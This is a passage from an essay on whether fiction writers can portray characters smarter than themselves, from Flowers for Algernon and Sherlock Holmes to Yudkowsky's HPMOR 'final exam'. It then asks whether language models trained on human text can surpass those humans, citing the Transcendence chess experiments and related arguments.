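A writer can also begin with an animal or a person of low intelligence, as Vinge did with his chimpanzee, so that the higher intelligence isn't hopelessly out of reach. SF Encyclopedia describes this as a way round the problem. Bertram Atkey used it as early as 1921 in "Slave of the Pit", in which a head injury turns a dull labourer into a near-genius, nearly wrecking his marriage, and a second blow to the head turns him back. Stapledon followed *Odd John* with *Sirius* (1944), about an intelligent dog. SF Encyclopedia considers *Sirius* the more successful of the two in some ways, perhaps because it is so hard to find language for an experience that neither reader nor writer can fully comprehend.

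The best-known example is Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, a 1959 short story that he expanded into a novel in 1966. Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, has an experimental treatment that temporarily makes him a genius, and he tells most of the story in his diary. Readers have seen what he couldn't do before, so even ordinary competence looks like a great achievement. By the time he surpasses Keyes's own intelligence, if he ever does, they are used to watching him improve and will probably expect him to continue.

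One scene near the peak of Charlie's intelligence shows how Keyes writes what he couldn't draw from experience. Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) describes Professor Nemur, the project's leader, explaining the biology of Charlie's disability to a group of scientists when Charlie interrupts. Charlie refutes much of what Nemur has said by citing a new theory of enzyme fusion, published only days before in the *Hindu Journal of Psychopathology*. The others haven't read it because it hasn't been translated yet, and Charlie concludes that they are frauds.

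Keyes needed the name of a researcher, the title of a journal and a phrase that sounds like biochemistry to write this. Neither the scientists in the room nor the reader can judge the refutation, because the paper doesn't exist. Readers can tell that Charlie knows more languages than his doctors and keeps up with more journals, but a very well-read person could do the same. They can also recognise the social situation, because most people have seen an expert squirm when somebody mentions an important work he hasn't read.

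SF Encyclopedia still says, with good reason, that the story gives a "surprisingly convincing" glimpse of what genius must feel like. A critic who isn't a superhuman genius can't check this against experience, but much of what Charlie feels doesn't depend on how intelligent he has become. People know what it is like to outgrow a teacher, lose patience with old friends, or notice an ability slipping away, and Keyes could intensify those feelings. The reversal at the end returns Charlie to a level of intelligence that Keyes can write without invention, and leaves the reader with what SF Encyclopedia calls an almost intolerable sense of loss. It solves the same narrative problem as Victor's drowning, but here the loss is also the point of the story.

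Reactor goes further and argues that Charlie's intelligence mainly serves to show how society ranks people by their minds. The people above him used to look down on him, and he does the same to them as soon as he rises. If this is what the book is about, the reader needs to believe that Charlie has overtaken the professors but doesn't need to know whether enzyme fusion works, so the story doesn't need anything Keyes left out.

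### Writing from the inside

Thomas M. Disch took a greater risk in *Camp Concentration*, which *New Worlds* serialised in 1967. The novel is the journal of Louis Sacchetti, a poet imprisoned for refusing to fight. The authorities move him to Camp Archimedes, a secret prison where experimenters give the inmates Pallidine, a drug that enormously increases their ability to learn but destroys their bodies. Sacchetti eventually receives the drug too. According to SF Encyclopedia, the prose becomes steadily richer and more difficult to reflect his growing intelligence.

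With this device, the author has to produce the thing he is describing. Keyes could mention a theory without having one, but Disch had to write any brilliant sentence he gave Sacchetti. Readers can examine whatever is fine in the later journal, but Disch was able to write it, with time to revise, so it can't show a mind beyond his own. Difficulty is an even weaker sign, since a page can be hard to follow either because the thought is deep or because the writer is obscure or showing off. Readers who already believe that the narrator is becoming a genius are likely to assume the thought is deep.

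Disch also puts arguments on the page. Sacchetti debates the value of art and of life with a scientist named Skilliman, who usually wins and at one point turns Milton's sympathy for Satan against Sacchetti. Readers can follow these debates and judge whether Skilliman deserved to win, which they can't do with Victor's six-hour speech. But Reactor compares the debates to Cormac McCarthy's play *The Sunset Limited*, in which two unenhanced men argue about the same question in a New York apartment. Though meant as praise, the comparison suggests that ordinary people could make these arguments. Disch still hides the achievements that ordinary people couldn't manage. The prisoners use a nonverbal language they invented to build a machine that swaps minds between bodies, and readers learn of it only after it has worked.

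Chiang tried writing from inside a superhuman mind in "Understand" (1991), long before he wrote about Beresford. Leon Greco, a hologram designer, comes out of a deep coma after doctors treat him with "hormone K", which repairs his brain and also makes him more and more intelligent. He narrates the story himself, without a baffled journalist as intermediary. According to Rec League's *Understand*, his new abilities include perceiving overall patterns, controlling his bodily functions and inventing a language to help him think.

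Chiang can tell us that this language exists and what it does for Greco, but only in English. The close reading *BALOTC 3* quotes a smaller example. While calculating how light would reflect from a pair of helical gears for an advertisement, Greco finds that he can also manage the people around him. He dismisses the gears as "a trite metaphor for cooperative action". Readers get the remark, which any intelligent designer might make, and are told that he is doing the calculation. The combination is persuasive because the dry remark sounds like it comes from someone who finds the calculation easy.

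Greco also meets an opponent of his own kind, Reynolds, and SF Encyclopedia says that their conflict "ascends to dizzying levels of abstract cognition". A rival helps the author because readers who can't judge Greco's moves themselves can watch how Reynolds responds, much as spectators at a chess match can judge a move by a strong opponent's reply. A real chess opponent would exploit a bad move even if nobody else had noticed it, but Chiang decides what both men do, so Reynolds can't find a flaw in Greco's plan unless Chiang has found it first.

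Many readers have been convinced anyway. The reviewer at David's Book World says "Understand" was the story that made him begin to see why Chiang is so acclaimed. SF Encyclopedia finds even the superman in Taine's pulpy *Seeds of Life* vivid, but is less impressed by Frank Herbert, who often relies on enigmatic hints, "as if he knew more than he is telling". Critics are well placed to judge how these minds come across on the page. But to credit an author with superior thought, they would need something from the book they could test, such as a proof or a plan that works, and Greco's gears and Charlie's enzymes provide nothing of that kind.

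## How authors write solutions they could not have found on the spot

Arthur Conan Doyle could decide on the answer to a Sherlock Holmes puzzle before he wrote the clue, which is much easier than working out the answer from the clue alone. Holmes explains his reasoning, so readers can follow him from a stain on a visitor's sleeve to the visitor's trade, whereas they can't check Charlie Gordon's work on enzymes. The stories therefore seem to supply reasoning that anyone can test, which novels about superhuman minds leave out.

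### Holmes at breakfast

Conan Doyle joked about this in *How Watson Learned the Trick* (1924), a very short story written for Queen Mary's dolls' house. Over breakfast, Dr Watson tells Holmes that his methods are superficial and easily acquired. Holmes asks him to demonstrate, and Watson offers four deductions. Holmes praises them one by one, then explains that they are all wrong.

| What Watson sees | What he concludes | Holmes's explanation |
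|---|---|---|
| Holmes, usually tidy, hasn't shaved | He got up preoccupied | He has sent his razor to be sharpened |
| He groans over a letter from someone called Barlow | Barlow is a client whose case is going badly | Barlow is his dentist, confirming an appointment |
| He turns to the financial page and exclaims | He has begun to speculate | The cricket is on the page beside it |
| He is wearing a black coat, not his dressing gown | He expects an important visitor | He has to go to the dentist |

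Watson's observations are all accurate. If Conan Doyle had wanted him to be right, he could have kept the whole breakfast and changed only Holmes's last few replies. He could also have given the scene to Holmes as a real display of brilliance, by working backwards:

1. Decide on the answer. The man has an early appointment with a dentist called Barlow.
2. Ask what traces this would leave, such as a letter, a groan and a coat.
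3. Put those traces in the scene, and leave out anything that points elsewhere.
4. Have the detective move from the traces to the answer as if no other answer were possible.

The author only has to judge how likely a man with an appointment is to wear the coat, while the detective has to judge how likely a man wearing the coat is to have an appointment, which means considering every other reason he might be wearing it.

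The two answers can be far apart. Suppose that Holmes expects an important visitor on one morning in ten, and wears the black coat on 90 per cent of those mornings. On the other mornings he wears it 20 per cent of the time, for the dentist or the bank. The chance that a visitor is coming, given the coat, is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

So a visitor would explain the coat very well, but Watson, who says it "proves" that one is coming, would be wrong two times out of three. An error becomes more likely when there are several deductions in a row. If four independent deductions are each 80 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so a real detective this good would usually get at least one of them wrong.

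In *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the podcast Writing Excuses, the novelist Dan Wells admires Conan Doyle for giving readers the clues. His example is "The Red-Headed League", in which Holmes looks at a man's dirty knees and realises that the man has been digging his way into the next building. Readers can look back and feel that they might have solved it. But gardening also dirties a man's knees, and the story leaves out the many innocent gardeners a real detective would meet.

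Edgar Allan Poe, whose detective Dupin came before Holmes, admitted in an August 1846 letter, *Edgar Allan Poe to Phillip P. Cooke*, that people thought his detective stories cleverer than they were "on account of their method and air of method". He asked what ingenuity there was in unravelling a web that the author himself had woven. Similarly, an author who wants a prodigy to factorise 8,051 at a glance can start with 83 and 97 and multiply them.

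*Spock vs Holmes* (2021) agrees that it is easy to make Holmes right, but finds his reasoning impressive anyway. It describes a medical school course that compared how Holmes solved his cases with how a doctor might reach a diagnosis. A real doctor has to start from the symptoms, so some of Holmes's method must work outside fiction. His advice to collect facts before forming a theory certainly does. His most famous rule, that whatever remains after you eliminate the impossible must be true, is riskier. It works only if your list of possibilities includes the right answer, and Watson's list did not include a dentist. Conan Doyle could make sure that Holmes's list included the right answer.

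### Three ways to cheat

Yudkowsky has described such methods from the author's side. According to katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, he had recently finished a series of Tumblr posts on the subject by that December. Arbital summarises three "sneaky artifices" from his guide:

- The author can plant whatever will help with a problem in earlier chapters, while the character has to solve it on the fly.
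- The author can choose only puzzles that the character is able to solve, while the character seems to cope with whatever the world throws up.
- The author can declare that an idea that seems very good does in fact work, which in life happens much less often.

Wells used the first in his novel *Bluescreen*. The heroine, a gamer and hacker who can't fight, needs to stop two gangs from shooting at each other. Everyone in the book has a computer in their head, and Wells had already mentioned the advertisements that pop up in people's vision. She uses the advertising system to blind both gangs. If Wells hadn't already mentioned the advertisements when he thought of this, he could have gone back and added them.

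Declared success may be the most powerful of the three, because readers rarely notice it. Suppose one in five of an inventor's most promising ideas works. A novelist whose ideas are equally good can write a heroine whose ideas all work. The heroine will seem far more gifted than the inventor, although her ideas are no better. One hostile reviewer of Yudkowsky's fiction made a similar complaint, that the young hero mostly looks at a problem, thinks very hard and then knows the answer.

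Yudkowsky claims all three artifices allow only "a limited violation of Vinge's Law". A character can sometimes show more intelligence than the author put in as labour, but "You cannot get something for nothing." Somebody still has to think of the idea that seems very good. He blames Hollywood's stereotyped geniuses on writers who want to depict genius without doing any mental work.

Mr Spock, the logical officer in *Star Trek*, shows what can go wrong. His writers often had him announce precise, low odds of success, which the crew then beat. *Spock vs Holmes* reports that Julia Galef tallied his predictions for her book *The Scout Mindset* and found that the more confident he was, the less likely he was to be right. The writers made Spock sound like a careful forecaster but needed him to be wrong for suspense, whereas Holmes's author makes sure the facts agree with him.

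### The final exam

In February 2015 Yudkowsky gave the problem to his readers, near the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long online novel in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. Chapter 113 leaves Harry naked, with only his wand, facing the dark wizard Voldemort and 36 of his Death Eater followers. Yudkowsky called this the readers' "final exam" and gave them 60 hours to find a way for Harry to escape immediate death. If anyone posted a workable solution in time, the story would continue to chapter 121. Otherwise it would have "a shorter and sadder ending".

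The conditions were that nobody would come to rescue Harry and that he could use only powers the story had already shown. He could not persuade Voldemort to become good. The Death Eaters would fire if he raised his wand or spoke in anything but Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie. He also couldn't use his time-travel device unless he could reach it without help from his future self.

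Yudkowsky cited Vinge's principle and allowed Harry to think of anything that a reader could explain how to do. An answer like "Harry talks Voldemort round" would not count unless the reader could work out what Harry should say. This ruled out the novelist's usual shortcut of reporting that a brilliant speech succeeded without writing the speech.

Volunteers catalogued the replies and summarized 1,843 of them, including jokes, admissions of defeat and reviews that proposed nothing. Readers suggested digging a tunnel, making fog, and convincing Voldemort that Harry would be useful alive. The fourth reply on the volunteers' list proposed running a carbon wire through Voldemort's brain, and several other readers soon suggested much the same thing.

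They were close. Harry had already discovered partial transfiguration, a way to change part of an object into something else, which other wizards thought impossible. In chapter 114 he keeps Voldemort talking while he turns a small part of his wand into threads of carbon nanotubes and loops them round the Death Eaters' necks and Voldemort's wrists. The Death Eaters die, and Harry disables Voldemort. Readers got the longer ending, and *[FINAL CHAPTER] Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread* (2015) is about chapter 122.

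The exam has an unusual strength as a test of Vinge's law, because the readers were working on a problem they hadn't invented and couldn't alter. But Yudkowsky had invented it, and he had equipped Harry for it many chapters before. The readers knew that a solution probably existed and that it must use something already in the book, which is far more than people usually know about a difficult problem in life. One of them recalled that others had suggested threads of this kind within minutes of the chapter appearing, so Harry's basic idea was not beyond an attentive reader, though Harry is supposed to have it in about a minute while expecting to die.

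Readers also needed only one success among them to pass the exam. With so many trying, it measured what the best of them could do, not what a typical reader could. Yudkowsky had asked them to work alone, and one reader objected that two mathematicians together are cleverer than either is alone.

The complaints that followed were mostly about the artifices. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* (2015), a reader argued that the book had never clearly established that Harry could do this. He couldn't transfigure air, and his wand had to touch whatever he transfigured. The reader questioned whether a wand touches itself, since a gun can't shoot itself. The suggested fix was to have Harry varnish his wand in chapter 91, so that he could later transform the coating at its tip. Another reader doubted that anyone could loop a thread over a head several metres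 away, in the open air, and do it perfectly 36 times at the first attempt, as Yudkowsky had simply declared Harry did.

Readers had even more trouble with Voldemort, because the book had presented him as extraordinarily intelligent, yet he hadn't taken away Harry's wand. An author can spend months looking for the one good idea that a trapped hero needs. But a brilliant captor has to block every idea that anyone might have, and thousands of readers were looking for one that Voldemort had overlooked. The author's limits are therefore much easier to see in Voldemort than in Harry.

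Yudkowsky considered revising the chapter so that most of the Death Eaters watched the surroundings and one of them paralysed Harry while Harry's wand pointed at the ground. For the second change, he would also have had to revise chapter 15 or 28 to make it clear that Harry could transfigure things without holding the wand in an exact position. Readers proposed a simpler remedy, a line in which Voldemort says that he may want Harry to demonstrate a spell. Any of these changes might have made Voldemort look cleverer. An author can change earlier events to suit later ones, unlike a chess player, who can't go back to move 15 to reposition a rook he needs at move 40.

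Even a planned story can leave a puzzle unsolved. Yudkowsky had told readers the book's mysteries were meant to be solvable, but one reader in the thread on the final chapter regretted never learning how magic worked. An author can finish the book after letting Harry make a few discoveries about magic, without inventing the whole theory.

### Months at the desk, seconds on the page

Besides holding back the theory, an author can spend much longer on a problem than the character does. According to Arbital, the science fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to solve or compose. He added that superhumanly intelligent characters are still very hard to write. An author can easily make a character seem fast because readers don't see how long the author took. In Vinge's terms, extra time lets an author write a weakly superhuman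 character but not a strongly superhuman one.

Wells took a few days to think of the advertisements that his heroine comes up with in seconds. Writing Excuses turned this into an exercise. Listeners write down the first solution they can think of to a character's problem, spend a week researching it and collecting others, and then compare them all. The character can then come up with the best one immediately.

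Authors can also get help from other people. Mary Robinette Kowal, another of the podcast's hosts, has severe difficulty with arithmetic, but the heroine of her novel *The Calculating Stars* is a brilliant mathematician. When the heroine addresses a congressional hearing, she explains only about a sixteenth of a very long formula, which Kowal took from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun's plan for a voyage to Mars. For other technical passages, Kowal leaves blanks in the manuscript and asks an expert to fill them. She says the resulting character is "literally smarter than I am". It would be safer to say that the character knows more than Kowal, who can insert the expert's answer without understanding it but can't extend it to a new case without asking again.

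Conan Doyle also borrowed. The Strand Magazine's *Some Letters of Conan Doyle* (1930) traces an incident in "The Problem of Thor Bridge" to a German case, and the code in "The Dancing Men" to a child's scribbled drawing. The German case is the more useful kind of borrowing, because real events had already shown that such an incident was possible.

Kowal also uses a method that needs no mathematics. Other characters treat her heroine as the fastest calculator alive, so Kowal can usually just give the results. Early in a story, she may show a character considering and rejecting several plans, then later have the character go straight to an answer. Readers assume that the character thought just as carefully out of sight. Kowal sometimes also deletes a few steps of the reasoning, so that the character reaches the answer just before the reader does.

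Some readers refuse to make that assumption. One complains about Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, whose hero is a master of games and has to compete at Azad, a game that an empire uses to choose its ruler. Banks never works out Azad in any real detail, so readers hear about daring strategies but have no rules or moves to judge them by. The same reader accepts *The Master of Go* because its author, Yasunari Kawabata, based the novel on a real match he reported on. Another reader replied that leaving out the moves matters only if the story is about the game, and not if the game is a setting for something else. That is a good defence of Banks as a novelist, but it doesn't show that he could have played Azad.

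### Problems the author did not invent

All these devices can make a character look more intelligent than the author. We can test which of them, if any, add real problem-solving ability by asking which would help the author solve a stranger's problem from outside the book.

| Device | What it does in a story | With the stranger's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | Turns days of thought into seconds | Helps, by letting the author consider more options |
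| Research | Gives the character facts the author had to look up | Helps, if someone has recorded the facts |
| Other people's ideas | Gives the character an expert's answer | Helps, if someone has the answer or can find it |
| Repeated drafts | Hides the failed attempts | Helps, if the author can recognise a failure |
| Planted clues and tools | Puts what the character needs within reach | No help, because the facts are already fixed |
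| Chosen puzzles | Keeps the character away from impossible cases | No help, because the stranger chose the problem |
| Declared success | Makes every good idea work | No help, because the idea may fail |

Most scenes mix the two kinds. Wells spent days thinking, which would also have helped him in a real emergency that lasted long enough, but the advertising system would have been there only if somebody had built it.

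The useful devices have limits too. A writer who can't tell a good solution from a bad one may revise for years without getting any closer, and more time helps only if the author could work out the answer, however slowly. These devices can honestly produce a character who thinks in a moment what the author, with helpers, could have thought in a year. That character is much smarter than the author was on any one day. Whether this breaks Vinge's law depends on whether "author" means one person or everyone whose work went into the page.

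Conan Doyle also faced problems he had not invented, and his record with them was mixed. As *Spock vs Holmes* notes, he fell for the Cottingley fairies, a hoax Holmes should have caught. But he also took up the cases of real prisoners. *An Intimate Study of Sherlock Holmes* (Conan Doyle, 1918) discusses Oscar Slater, who had been convicted of murdering a Miss Gilchrist. Conan Doyle could take his time and read all the evidence, including what witnesses had told a later commission, and he was certain that Slater was innocent. But unlike in his fiction, he couldn't add a clue to the crime scene or decide how the court responded, and Slater was still in prison when the essay appeared.

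## Whether a model can outplay the people it learned from

A language model training on the Sherlock Holmes stories sees the words in order, so it has to work out the answer from the clues, whereas Conan Doyle could start from the answer. The model has to do the same with plenty of other text, which is a problem for the claim that no simulated character can be significantly smarter than the people who wrote the training text.

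People often arrive at that claim on their own. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes a conversation at a housewarming party, where someone suggested that human intelligence would limit language models because they learn from human writing. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models, and GPT-N stands for some future one.) The idea has an obvious appeal and amounts to Vinge's law with humanity as the author, though the person dropped it within minutes.

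### Harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He suggested that the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. One line might read 8,051, 83, 97. The writer could have multiplied the factors to get 8,051, but the model receives 8,051 first and has to predict 83. If it can predict only that a two-digit prime comes next, it can give each of the 21 candidates a probability of about 5 per cent. To do much better, it has to do at least some of the factoring.

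Training puts a number on the difference. For each token, the model pays a penalty of

−log₂(p) bits

where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Treating each prime as a single token for simplicity, a confident correct prediction costs nothing, while a guess among 21 candidates costs about 4.4 bits. With ten-digit primes there are about 404 million candidates, so a model that can't factorise pays nearly 29 bits a line. The person who made the list still needed only one multiplication. A model that learned to factorise would pay less, so training goes on rewarding improvement after the model has matched everything the writer could do.

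Yudkowsky argued that a predictor isn't limited to the intelligence of the person it predicts, though he didn't expect GPT to factorise large numbers. Another of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a jumble of characters, and is easy to run forwards but designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Anyone with the right program can produce such a list, but a model would have to reverse the function to predict each text from its hash.

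Much of the internet also reports things its writers didn't make up. A scientist copies her results from an instrument, and a journalist writes down who won the election. Predicting these texts in advance would take knowledge the scientist and journalist didn't have. One reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* concluded that the internet's text came from both humans and the universe.

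A model also has less time than an author, who can spend months on a puzzle that a heroine solves in seconds. To predict her answer, the model would have to solve the puzzle itself in the few moments of calculation it gets for each token, unless the earlier text had given the answer away.

Making a slip of the tongue takes no skill, but predicting which slip you will make requires knowing you extremely well. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress playing you. She guesses which errors you would make and makes them on stage, without necessarily being as error-prone as you are. Likewise, a model that simulates a character's errors need not be as error-prone as the character.

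In the essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus made the broader claim that what a model can learn from its training examples is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum" rather than by the most capable of them. On this view, the examples together carry evidence about how the world works, and a good enough predictor could apply it to situations that none of the writers met. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) quotes janus's passage in order to dispute it.

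To support this, janus cites the Decision Transformer, a model that learned from random attempts at various tasks and could then perform them well. As a toy example, suppose one recorded walk goes from the station to the market, and another from the market to the harbour. A model could learn from them how to get from the station to the harbour, even though nobody in the data made that whole trip. janus adds that it might not be easy to get such knowledge out of a model.

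*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* replies that as a model improves, its predictions come closer to the text people put on the internet, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. More training could therefore take an ability away. Children learning English often say "goed" because they have learned the rule for past tenses, then stop once they learn the exceptions. A half-trained model might similarly go beyond its data until further training brought its predictions closer to that data.

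The same essay argues that text may not contain enough evidence for a model to learn what janus wants it to learn. Many accounts of the human mind would fit everything people have written, and a model that only reads can't run an experiment to choose between them. Even perfect reasoning from the evidence would leave it unsure which account is right.

A model may also have learned something that no writer knew and still leave it out of an answer. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines training texts full of astronomical observations that follow a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If you ask the model where Venus will be on 16 June, it should repeat the error an astronomer would make. If you give it the opening of an observer's report, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the true position. The example is hypothetical,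 but it shows that whether anyone finds out what a model has learned can depend on how the request is worded.

### What a demanding goal leaves open

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post agreed that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but disliked his argument for it. One objected that you can infer very little about whoever is attempting a task from its difficulty. If someone offers you a million dollars to settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, within five minutes, the task is very hard and the incentive is strong, but the offer doesn't make you any smarter.

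Another commenter proposed a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but written in a strong code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A player who ignores the code and picks at random will still win a third of the games, so playing such a difficult game isn't evidence of genius.

The list of primes is weak evidence for the same reason. If one token in a million belonged to such a list, learning to factorise ten-digit primes would reduce a model's average penalty by less than 0.00003 bits per token. The model could gain far more by getting slightly better at ordinary prose. When a commenter asked GPT to hash a word, it produced a string with the right length and the right kinds of characters, but the string was otherwise nonsense. Matching the format was probably enough to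 predict most hashes about as well as anyone needs to.

Limited resources can also make a predictor behave much like an imitator. If people regularly go wrong at the same step of a calculation, the easiest way to predict their answer may be to go through the same faulty steps. Random slips are rarely worth the effort of predicting. Another reader suggested a test of how much a model depends on human methods. The model first forecasts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the imagined person's forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people take.

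The sharpest dispute was over Yudkowsky's statement that it was a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being an actual human. Critics couldn't see how to compare the two. A brain also makes predictions, such as what the eyes will see next, and making those perfectly would require understanding practically everything in the observable world. Neither task has an upper limit to its difficulty, so you can compare them only after setting a required level of performance for each. At the level people and models had reached in 2023, humans and GPT-4 would each have failed at the other's task.

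Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do GPT's task, so nobody should expect training to stop rewarding improvement at the human level. Readers who later reviewed the post disagreed about this defence. One accused him of a motte-and-bailey, which means retreating from a bold claim to a modest one when challenged. Another thought he had reached a true conclusion by an invalid step, and a third thought his critics had misread him.

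The modest claim is enough to answer the person at the party, who had assumed that a model trained on human text can't surpass humans. But it doesn't show whether any real model has surpassed the people it learned from. To check that, we need a measure of how good those people are. Most writing doesn't come with one, but online chess games do, because the website gives every player a rating.

### Chess without the good players

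In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on chess games, leaving out the stronger players, to see whether a model could outperform every member of the group it learned to imitate. They call this transcendence.

Their games came from Lichess, a free chess website that recorded about a billion games between January and October 2023. The team made separate training sets from these, with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500, and named the resulting models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500. Each model has about 50 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which is tiny for a language model.

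The models learned chess entirely from text. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and the models learned to predict the next character. The team didn't give them a board, the rules, or any information about how strong the players were. A model could write an illegal move, or something that wasn't a move at all. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

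Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. The team had first rated these levels at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 by having Stockfish play bots on Lichess. They also varied the sampling temperature from 1.5 down to 0.001, at which a model almost always picks its most likely option.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450. ChessFormer 1000 was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, so it outrated the best of them by 450 to 500 points. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 should score only 5 to 7 per cent against it. At a temperature of 1, where a model chooses each move with the probability it predicts for its training players, this advantage disappeared. ChessFormer 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

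To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move the model made at a temperature of 0.001, they sampled 100 moves from the same position at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent. It also raised how often the model played the move Stockfish rated highest, from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

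The low temperature produced an average gain of about two percentage points per move, but it helped most in a small number of positions, and in some the gain was more than five points. Even a small average gain could therefore turn a weak player into a decent one, because a few bad moves can decide the game, as with RandomBlue.

### Why a vote can beat the voters

The same paper contains a proof that a model can't do this by plain sampling, at least in a simplified setting. Suppose that k players face the same kinds of position equally often, and that a model has unlimited data about their moves. The best it can do as a predictor is to give every move the average of the probabilities with which the players choose it. Write R₁ for the first player's average success over a set of test positions, R₂ for the second's, and so on. If the model picks its moves with the predicted probabilities, its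 own average success is

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

In effect, the model picks a player at random for each move, much as RandomBlue picks from your guesses about Deep Blue. If three players find the right move in 50, 60 and 70 per cent of positions, the model finds it in 60 per cent. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the best player always does at least as well as the model (Proposition 1).

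Lowering the temperature makes likely moves more likely and unlikely moves less likely. The software usually raises each move's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When T is near zero, the model almost always plays the move that its training players choose most often, as if they had voted on it.

Whether the players vote well depends on how their errors are spread. If 40 per cent of them choose the best move and the other 60 per cent are split evenly among six bad moves, the best move wins the vote, although most players got it wrong. But if 50 per cent fall for the same tempting blunder, 40 per cent find the best move and 10 per cent play something else, the blunder wins.

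| Temperature | Best move played, errors scattered | Best move played, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

In both columns 40 per cent of the players find the best move, so the two groups are equally good and differ only in the pattern of their mistakes. Yet the same setting makes the model choose the best move every time in one case and a wrong move every time in the other. The votes alone are not enough to determine which case applies.

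Voting can also help when every player has a bad habit. Suppose one player chooses the best move 45 per cent of the time and a reckless attack the other 55 per cent. Another player also chooses the best move 45 per cent of the time but otherwise retreats too timidly. Each player's most frequent choice is a mistake. Averaging their choices gives the best move 45 per cent and each bad move 27.5 per cent, so a model that samples from this average at a low temperature will almost always play the best move.

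A model can also outplay a single teacher whose mistakes are random. If he plays the best move 70 per cent of the time and otherwise moves at random, the move he plays most often is the best one, and a model that always plays it will beat him. Zhang and colleagues use this idea to explain why ChessFormer 1500 failed. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't differ from a 2000 player in the same way. On this account, the stronger players' errors are more alike, so voting doesn't remove them.

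They tested this by measuring how much the players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. As they expected, the choices varied most in the set capped at 1000 and least in the set capped at 1500. However, most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, and many games are decided in between.

The results also fit a simpler explanation. None of the three models got much above 1500, which may be about the limit for a program with 50 million parameters that isn't shown the board. If so, ChessFormer 1500 failed because it had reached that limit, and cleverer voting wouldn't have helped. Training a much larger model on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

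ChessFormer 1000 still refutes the strongest version of the claim that a model can't outplay the people it learned from. It learned only by imitating people whose ability we know, and it played far better than any of them.

### Specialists who never met

Chess players all face the same starting position, but writers choose their subjects. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model might outperform every one of its sources. In skill denoising, the model removes scattered errors. In skill selection, it answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In skill generalization, it combines what several people know to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

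Selection doesn't need a low temperature, because it removes Proposition 1's assumption that everyone is equally likely to deal with every question. Imagine a lawyer and a doctor who are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60 per cent. If they wrote equal amounts on both subjects, a model sampling from their combined writing would also score 60. But suppose the lawyer writes 80 per cent of what the model reads about law, and the doctor 80 per cent of what it reads about medicine. The model's score in either field is then

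0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent

which is better than either of them. The result depends on people writing mostly about what they know. If the doctor wrote 80 per cent of the legal text and the lawyer 80 per cent of the medical text, the model would score 42 per cent and do worse than both. Cunningham points out that this may really happen with subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write most may be among the least accurate.

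Abreu and colleagues tested the three routes with invented facts, so that a model could not have learned the answers elsewhere. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, an online database, and had another model replace the people and places with fictional ones. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs about this imaginary world. The team trained a language model on the paragraphs and checked how many of the true facts it could complete.

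In the denoising experiment, the experts made independent random errors. A model trained on 100 experts, each with only 20 per cent of the facts right, answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it stayed close to the experts' level, as we would expect from Proposition 1.

For selection, the team divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and varied how strictly the experts kept to their own. At the strictest setting, an expert who was always wrong about a subject never wrote about it. At the loosest, he still wrote about 20 per cent of the facts he came across in that subject, and got them all wrong. Each expert knew 1 per cent of the world in some runs and 10 per cent in others. With enough experts who mostly kept to their subjects, the model answered almost everything correctly.

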